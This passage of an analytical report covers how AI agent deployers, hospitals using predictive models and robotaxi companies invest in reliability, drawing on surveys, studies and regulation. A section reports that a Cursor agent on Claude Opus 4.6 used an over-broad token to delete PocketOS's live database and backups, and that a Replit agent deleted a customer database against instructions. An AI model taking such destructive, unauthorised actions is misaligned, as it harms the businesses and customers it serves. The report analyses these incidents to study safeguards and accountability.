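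Which of the two theoretical models is more realistic may depend on the customer. A large bank that tests an AI model before negotiating a contract is closer to Tsoy's deployer. A small firm that pays a list price cannot pay less for an AI model that needs more work, so it is closer to the deployer in the other. In both theoretical models, a moderate requirement on the provider does not lower safety, so a government unsure which one applies has a reason not to regulate deployers alone.

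### What deployers do in practice

Both papers are theoretical. Evidence on real deployers comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 agents and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 concerned agents already in use or in a pilot.

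Of the 60 of these deployers who said how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said it takes at most ten. Of the 31 who described how they evaluate their agent, 74% rely on people to check its output. That figure is especially rough, since even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers) and instead used customer feedback, expert review and live comparisons between versions.

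A low limit on steps makes sense because errors build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task 90% of the time and a hundred-step task 37% of the time. Real agents may do worse. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and finds that agents on long tasks often lose track of the goal or repeat actions that have already failed. However, many of the figures it reviews come from older models, and the length of task that agents can complete has grown quickly.

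Deployers also limit what an agent can damage. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a sequence of steps that people had laid out in advance. One team's agent investigates faults in software systems but has read-only access to them, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to change. Other teams first test an agent's changes in an isolated copy of the system. Of the surveyed agents, 52% serve the company's own employees, who are better placed than customers to catch a mistake.

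All of this is investment in reliability, though little of it would appear in a budget under that name. A company that makes its agent stop and wait for approval gives up some of the labour savings it hoped for. Pan and colleagues found that teams knowingly accept this tradeoff, and that reliability is their biggest development problem. No outside standard appears to be forcing them to do so, so the finding fits Tsoy's prediction that deployers will invest when they bear the losses themselves.

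The sample probably makes deployers look more careful than they are. The researchers looked for agents that had reached real users, and recruited partly through their own professional networks. A business that abandoned an agent after giving it too much freedom would be unlikely to appear in the sample.

Deployers seem less attentive to harms to others. The interviewed teams put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, although 69% of surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. Some of that data concerns customers or patients, who would suffer part of the harm from a leak. The teams did take some precautions, such as read-only access and contracts that stop the provider from training on their data.

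How well people check an agent's work is also unclear. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing an automated test as a guarantee that the code was correct. That saves time but misses any errors the test doesn't catch.

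### What the makers of agents disclose

Many deployers buy a finished agent instead of building one, and need to know how well its maker has tested it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected the information publicly available as of December 31, 2025 about 30 widely used agents. For each agent, they looked for eight kinds of safety information, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135.

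The gaps were largest where businesses are the main customers. Information was missing for 66% of the items on agents for business workflows, 60% on agents that operate a web browser, and 44% on chat assistants. Only four of the 30 agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Evaluations of the underlying model are more common but less useful to a deployer, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions.

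A maker may invest in reliability without disclosing it. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company test the security of its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A maker may keep such results private because they would help competitors, attackers or someone suing it. The researchers recorded "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist.

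There are still reasons to suspect that some of the tests never happened. The researchers gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, so a company with good results could easily have shown them, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Makers were also more willing to publish results that help sales. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, while 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

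The silence weakens the incentive to invest in reliability, whatever the reason for it, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. Many makers of business agents also leave the safeguards to the customer. They offer optional controls but say little about what is built in, so the customer has to decide how much protection to add without knowing how much is already there.

Published research shows a similar gap. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as errors in medicine or finance. The researchers blame commercial incentives. But the universities' share was only 6%, so something else must also be holding this research back. A likely cause is limited access to data, since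 the companies hold nearly all the records of how people use their models.

### Dependence on three model families

Nearly all of the 30 agents run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Most of the exceptions come from Chinese companies that use their own models. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, which only the provider can run or change.

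This dependence creates the risk of correlated failure that Tomei and colleagues described, whether from an outage or from an update that makes a model worse at some task. A deployer can protect itself by adding its own checks, but they don't fix the shared cause. It would gain little by also considering the harm to other businesses, because it cannot repair the model.

Changing providers is possible but takes work. Nine agents in the index, all for business use, let customers choose among model providers. But Pan and colleagues found that teams adapt their instructions and tests to the quirks of one model, and that even a newer version from the same provider can break an agent, so some teams keep the old model running beside the new one. A deployer that wants a working backup has to build and test its agent for each provider's model.

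Concentration also has advantages. Outside evaluators can learn a lot by studying a handful of models, and an improvement to one model reaches every business that uses it. In Tsoy's model, the provider does more safety work as it gains customers, because it can collect a little from each. Tsoy's model leaves out the cost of many customers failing at once, so it does not show whether the extra safety work makes up for the shared risk.

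### Why average accuracy is not enough

Companies usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in ways that matter a great deal to a company deploying them. Suppose each completes 80% of the company's routine tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 80 out of 100 and fails at the other 20, so the company can give those 20 to its staff. The second has an 80% chance of success at every task, so it has only a 33% chance of getting a given task right five times in a row, and nobody can tell in advance which attempt will fail.

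Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability in four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If a share p of the attempts succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². The first agent above scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0.36.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy the agent keeps when conditions change. If rewording the instructions cuts accuracy from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.75.
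- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Tasks that it rates at 90% should succeed about nine times in ten, and its failures should have lower ratings than its successes.
- Safety depends on how often the agent breaks a rule, such as issuing a wrong refund, and how serious the breach is.

It is hard to sum up the risk of rare disasters in one safety score. The score is 1 minus the frequency of breaches multiplied by their average severity, which ranges from 0.25 for a minor breach to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious breach in 2% of tasks scores 0.98, the same as one that commits a minor breach in 8%. But a company would consider a deleted database more than four times as bad as a small billing error. Because averages can hide such risks, the researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score. They also report frequency and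 severity separately.

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ending with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones.

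Some aspects of reliability also improved faster than others. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reached a different result on consistency. It compared five versions of OpenAI's coding agent, running on models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and found that the most accurate was also the most consistent. Arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task scores at least 0.96 for consistency, so the two measures have to converge as accuracy approaches 100%. They can differ widely on harder tasks, where an agent succeeds only some of the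 time.

The same agents underestimated their own accuracy. They passed 93% of the time on average, but their average stated confidence was only 32.1%. If a deployer sent every answer with a confidence below 50% to a person, its staff would probably spend most of their time checking correct work.

More recent results also show large differences in consistency between models. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 tasks were run repeatedly, the outcome varied on 18% of them for an agent labelled GPT-Sol and on 46% for one labelled Sonnet. The 50 tasks may have been unusually unstable, since Sonnet's results varied on only 25% of a larger set of 87. Each model's average score hardly changed between runs because gains on some tasks offset losses on others, so a buyer who looked only at averages would have missed the difference in consistency.

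If buyers compare agents by accuracy, makers have little reason to improve anything else. Deployers could change this by asking for other measurements before they buy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a standard test report for agents used in finance. The report gives a separate result for each aspect of reliability, and testers set a minimum for each before testing begins. This stops a company from choosing minimums that it already knows its agent meets. If banks or their regulators required such reports, the reports would work as an external standard.

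How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant when a person reviews everything it does. Working alone, the same agent would make an uncaught mistake in one of every ten tasks.

### An agent that deleted its deployer's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud company.

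According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It then used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that was meant for a narrow purpose but gave broad powers over the company's Railway account. With a single command, the agent deleted a whole storage volume, which also held the backups. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead describes routine maintenance in which the agent misread an instruction to clear out unused resources.

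One of the agent's written safety rules told it never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover deleting a storage volume. In The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, argued that written instructions to an agent are only advice and that real safeguards have to be in the systems it uses. Many news reports focused on the "confession" the agent produced when Crane's team questioned it, but the confession is weak evidence of the cause because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened.

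Rental businesses lost recent bookings, and some could not find records for people who had arrived to collect a car. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that it recovered its data two days later.

At least three precautions could have prevented or greatly reduced the loss: a backup stored elsewhere, a token with narrower permissions, or a request for confirmation before the deletion. None is expensive, and PocketOS had every reason to want them because losing its database threatened the whole business. As with CrowdStrike's untested file, it seems more likely that the company misjudged the risk than that it deliberately accepted it to save money.

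Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could each have made the accident less likely, but they had weaker reasons to act because most of the immediate harm fell on PocketOS and its customers. Each could also reasonably have expected one of the others to stop a mistake like this. Crane contacted lawyers and called for stricter controls, better backups and clearer accountability.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. Nobody knows how common such accidents are, because no one counts the businesses that give agents this kind of access without trouble.

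Earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said the company had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan changes but not make them. Replit supplies both the agent and the hosting for its customers' projects, so it could make these changes for all of them by itself. At PocketOS, different companies controlled the agent, the model and the storage.

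## Hospitals that check, or do not check, their predictive AI

Many American hospitals use software that predicts which patients will get worse, return after discharge or miss an appointment. It usually runs inside the hospital's electronic health record and calculates a risk score from data such as age and test results. Patients bear much of the harm from a bad prediction, so the hospital, as the deployer, has less of the incentive that leads deployers in Tsoy's model to invest in reliability. Hospitals report in a national survey whether they test this software on their own patients, which gives researchers a rare direct measure of deployers' investment in reliability.

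### Why a model can fail in a new hospital

Researchers usually measure a predictive model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a patient who develops the condition gets a higher score than one who does not. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

A model's alerts become less useful where the condition is rarer. Suppose a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, it produces 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients. In a hospital where 2% do, the same model produces 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so the share of correct alerts drops from 31% to 11%.

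Hospitals also differ in their patients, their record-keeping and how fast they run blood tests, and all of these change over time. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of models from Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital records software.

| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests |
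|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's performance figure for its deterioration model proved fairly accurate, and its figure for the readmission model was only slightly too high. But a model's average performance is a poor guide to its performance at any one hospital. Across nine hospitals in one network, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

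### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Random alerts at that rate would have missed 82%, so the model was of some use. But only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) who had not received timely antibiotics.

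Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful.

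Epic started work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic switched to an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also let hospitals train the model further on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version at four health systems that had each trained it on local patients. It performed better than the old version, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 at the same places. But each system needed a different alert threshold. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Michigan would have missed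 many more patients at Emory's threshold. Even with the right thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis.

In August 2025, three years after the release, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### What a local check involves

A hospital can begin with a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients but staff do not see the scores. Analysts then compare the scores with what happened to the patients and choose the score that should trigger an alert. They repeat the comparison for different groups to check for bias, such as more frequent false alarms for patients of one race. They also need to repeat these checks later, in case the model gets worse.

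Most of the cost is in skilled staff and data. Epic recommends training its new sepsis model on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. A hospital with 5,000 such visits a year would need seven years of records.

Small hospitals also have too few cases for a precise test. If 2% of those 5,000 visits involve sepsis, the hospital sees 100 cases a year, enough to estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about 10 percentage points. If only ten of those patients belong to a particular ethnic group, the margin of error for that group is about 30 points. So even a small hospital that wants to check its model might be able to measure accuracy but learn almost nothing about bias.

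*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* found that retraining one model on local data from Maryland and Florida made its predictions more accurate and reduced bias between groups.

### How many hospitals test their models

McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, describes a national study in *Health Affairs* led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of the 2,425 hospitals surveyed in 2023, 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% tested the models locally for accuracy and 44% for bias.

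Those percentages seem to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. A federal brief, ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, gives almost the same figures for that group and reports that another 29% tested some or a few of their models for bias. The table shows the brief's figures for hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

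| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Uses the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Uses another records vendor | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
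| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% |

Accuracy testing became more common overall, but the rate at independent hospitals hardly changed. The gap between them and hospitals in larger systems grew from 22 percentage points to 35. This could be partly because hospitals that had just adopted AI had not yet tested it. Many independent hospitals also have no predictive AI to test, since only 37% used it in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems.

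Nong's team found that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test their models. Hospitals that had built their own models were also more likely to test them than hospitals using one from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. A hospital that can build a model already has the staff and data to test it. Customers of the leading vendor nevertheless test more than other hospitals, perhaps because they tend to be larger and richer. The high rate at for-profit hospitals may reflect the policies of a few large chains.

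Very few hospitals say they do no testing. In 2024, 82% said they had tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% did not know, which leaves about 3%. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, so "don't know" may be a sign of weak oversight. The answers are self-reported, only about half of hospitals responded, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a quick comparison to a long silent trial.

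More recent data cover how many hospitals use AI, but not how many test it. Richwine, Everson and Nong report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, mostly to write notes from recorded appointments. Testing those notes is different from testing predictive AI, because an analyst has to judge text instead of comparing a score with an outcome.

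### What the FDA reviews and what it leaves alone

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional review the reasons for them.

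As of January 2026, the FDA no longer plans to enforce device rules on software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The examples below come from the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

| The FDA leaves alone software that... | The FDA still oversees it if it also... |
|---|---|
| predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
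| suggests a treatment plan for cognitive impairment | analyses brain scans |
| suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

The FDA's revised guidance makes only a limited change. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The training organisation CITI Program lists sepsis and stroke alerts among the tools the FDA still treats as devices. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis tool, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*.

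Even an FDA-cleared model can work badly in a particular hospital, for the reasons given above. Device rules generally do not cover billing and scheduling tools, because these do not diagnose or treat anyone. Use of these tools is also growing fastest. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year.

Voluntary guidance covers more of what hospitals do. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, jointly advised hospitals to set up AI governance, assess models for risk and bias, monitor their quality and report safety problems confidentially. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends three layers of checking: by the staff who use a tool, by risk managers and by internal auditors. Neither set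 of advice is an external standard as long as nobody outside a hospital checks whether the hospital follows it. The Joint Commission could change that by requiring local testing for accreditation.

### Weak incentive or lack of means

Nong's team suggests that a hospital might not test its models because testing costs money and needs technical skill, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Hospitals may also underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires it.

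Hospitals that test their predictive AI less seem mainly to lack the means. Hospitals with more money, more staff and their own models test more, and small ones often have too little data to test for bias. But money could also affect a hospital's priorities, which makes the cause harder to identify. Rose had the same problem explaining why less profitable airlines had more accidents.

Differences within hospitals are better evidence of weak incentives. Hospitals were less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, although the same staff could presumably test both. Nong thinks hospitals may wrongly see administrative tools as low-risk. At the University of California, San Francisco, clinicians examined a scheduling tool that predicted missed appointments partly from ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked the patients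 it rated likely to miss them. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. A hospital gains from fuller schedules while its patients lose that time, so it has little reason to look for the problem. The San Francisco clinicians did look, and instead of double-booking, their health system chose to offer flexible times, video visits and help with transport.

Hospitals have more reason to care about sepsis, because federal agencies judge them on it. This rewards better results, but a hospital may not know whether its model contributes to them, because a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks much like any other patient diagnosed late.

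Many independent hospitals therefore seem to leave models untested more because they lack the means than because their incentives are weak. For larger systems that still leave some models untested, weak incentives seem the better explanation. If a hospital has the means to test but doesn't, a testing requirement backed by inspections could change its behaviour, as could payments tied to testing. The same requirement might lead a small hospital to give up a useful model or produce a test report of little value. Nong suggests helping such hospitals through centres like the regional ones the government set up to help them install electronic records.

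A small hospital can skip a test without underinvesting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs any hospital $100,000 a year and prevents $10 of harm per visit. The test is then worth doing only at hospitals with more than 10,000 visits a year. If a shared team of analysts could do it for $30,000 a year per hospital, it would also be worth doing at a hospital with 5,000 visits. Hospitals would not need their own data scientists, though the test would still have to be run on each hospital's own patients.

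### Reporting harm after deployment

Testing before use cannot find every problem. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the government collect reports of harm from AI, as it already does for drugs and medical devices. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe events, and anyone could volunteer reports of lesser harms and near misses. The researchers warn that a broader requirement could discourage people from taking part or give regulators too many poor reports to handle.

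Such reports could reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise. If a software update made a model miss one extra patient at each of 100 hospitals, each hospital might put its missed case down to chance, but a regulator with all 100 reports could see the pattern. The FDA can already recall unsafe devices, so it could act on this information without a new law.

Reports are less useful for detecting a model that performs poorly all the time. The Michigan researchers went through every hospital stay to find the 1,709 sepsis patients that Epic's model missed, and few of those misses would have looked like a software failure to a doctor. Regulators would also need to know how many patients a model had scored, because a model could draw 50 reports by being dangerous or just by being widely used.

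Mandatory reporting could discourage testing. A hospital that monitors its models closely will find more harm to report than one that does not, and could face more lawsuits. Gailmard and colleagues say that any reporting system has to specify protections as well as penalties. One useful protection for hospitals would be to keep voluntary reports out of court.

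## Driverless car companies under permits, crash reporting and recalls

Driverless car failures are much easier to notice than hospital software failures. When a driverless taxi hits a fence, its cameras record the crash, bystanders can see whose car it is, and federal rules require the company to report it. The company usually both develops the driving software and runs the service, so it can't easily leave the safety work to somebody else, as model providers and deployers can in Tsoy's model.

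The United States has no federal standard for how well the software must drive. Federal rules cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, while the states test human drivers. The main companies are Waymo (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet), Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and, until 2024, General Motors' Cruise.

### Four controls on robotaxi companies

Robotaxi companies need permission from the states to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial use. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it thinks the cars are unsafe or the company has misled it. A second California agency must approve paid rides. Texas asked for much less until 2026, when it began requiring state authorisation, though companies there mostly certify their own compliance.

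Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a national total of more than 500,000 paid rides a week, so California could probably stop more than half of Waymo's business. If an average ride costs $20, a month's suspension there would cost Waymo about $31 million in revenue.

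Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report any crash in which the automation was on within the previous 30 seconds (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). At first companies had to report even trivial contact, but in June 2025 NHTSA raised the threshold closer to the one for reporting an ordinary crash to the police. Companies still don't have to report how many miles they drive, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most of them.

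NHTSA can also make a company recall cars with a safety defect. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own fleet, which is far cheaper than repairing thousands of customers' cars. The main effect of such a recall may be to make the company describe the fault in public. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because they were hitting chains and gates, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

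The fourth control is liability. A company that makes, owns and drives the car can blame few others for a crash, and Alphabet and Tesla could pay the damages from almost any crash. But most crashes injure few people, and damages of a few million dollars are small for companies that invest billions.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026 the federal government made it easier to put driverless cars on the road and began work on a driving standard. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. It also withdrew a proposed voluntary oversight programme, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

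In July, NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi from parts of eight equipment standards, including those on mirrors and windscreen wipers. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), the exemption lets NHTSA set operating conditions and revise them as the technology matures. Zoox has therefore accepted something like a federal permit. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need this exemption, and NHTSA has less control over them.

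The agency also put $5 million into a three-year project to gather data for the first performance standards. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wants to finish rules on driving behaviour before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The rules would list skills the software must have and tests to measure them. The first step is to ask the public how to do this, so a binding standard is probably years away.

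The Transportation Department has also asked Congress to override differing state laws and to require companies to have safety management systems, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If Congress ended the states' power to suspend permits before a federal standard was ready, it would remove the strongest outside check on robotaxi companies.

### Cruise's collision and closure

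On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day. Lawyers it later hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody at those meetings told the regulators. Staff had planned to show the video rather than describe the dragging, but a poor internet connection interrupted it at some of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

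On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information, so it is unclear whether Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been honest. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled 950 cars in November. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff.

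Cruise's fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company since 2016. Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Its settlement with the injured woman was between $8 million and $12 million, according to news reports. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition.

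General Motors might have given up on such an expensive project anyway. But Cruise lost more than a year while Waymo kept expanding, and that delay probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

Cruise's safety record already looked poor before the collision. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that were, or might have been, serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Cruise said it had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the autumn of 2023, which would make the rate roughly eight per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 1.56, and the rate for human drivers in the wider urban area was 2.4. Cruise drove mostly on busy city streets, so the human figure may be too low for a fair comparison. California still allowed Cruise to expand its paid service that August. A regulator can't make good use of its power to withdraw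 a permit if it lacks the data to judge when to do so.

### How much safer Waymo's cars are

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, across five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for average human drivers in the same places. Its cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo's own staff did this analysis, but they published their methods in peer-reviewed journals and let anyone download the data.

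The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently reviewed descriptions of 736 driverless-technology crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would plausibly have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a margin of error from 60% to 75%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also reports that the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco and that Austin had too few miles for a firm result.

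Waymo and the IIHS estimate nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but they compare Waymo's cars with very different human crash rates. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS uses 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate by almost half to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars mostly drive. The IIHS uses police reports without adjustment and includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. It also leaves out some minor injuries from Waymo's crashes, which offsets much of the difference in human rates.

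One reason for Waymo's low injury rate is that its cars are often empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes the IIHS counted, nobody was inside the Waymo car. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. If that holds elsewhere, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles driven with passengers. This is still roughly 65% below the human rate, although human-driven taxis cover empty miles too.

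Some critics say the comparison is unfair because many human drivers have old cars without automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims provide some evidence against this objection. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers. Waymo's claim rates were also lower than those of people driving recent models, by 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. But a trade group for insurers says insurers still lack enough claims data to set different prices for automated driving, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

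Crash rates also leave out some external harm, such as when a driverless car blocks an ambulance and a patient reaches hospital late. In July 2026, NHTSA told driverless car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.

### What Tesla discloses

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and later removed the monitors in most places. In July 2026 it told investors that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). It gave much more detail in an October safety report (Tesla Mag, 2026, *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*).

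| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
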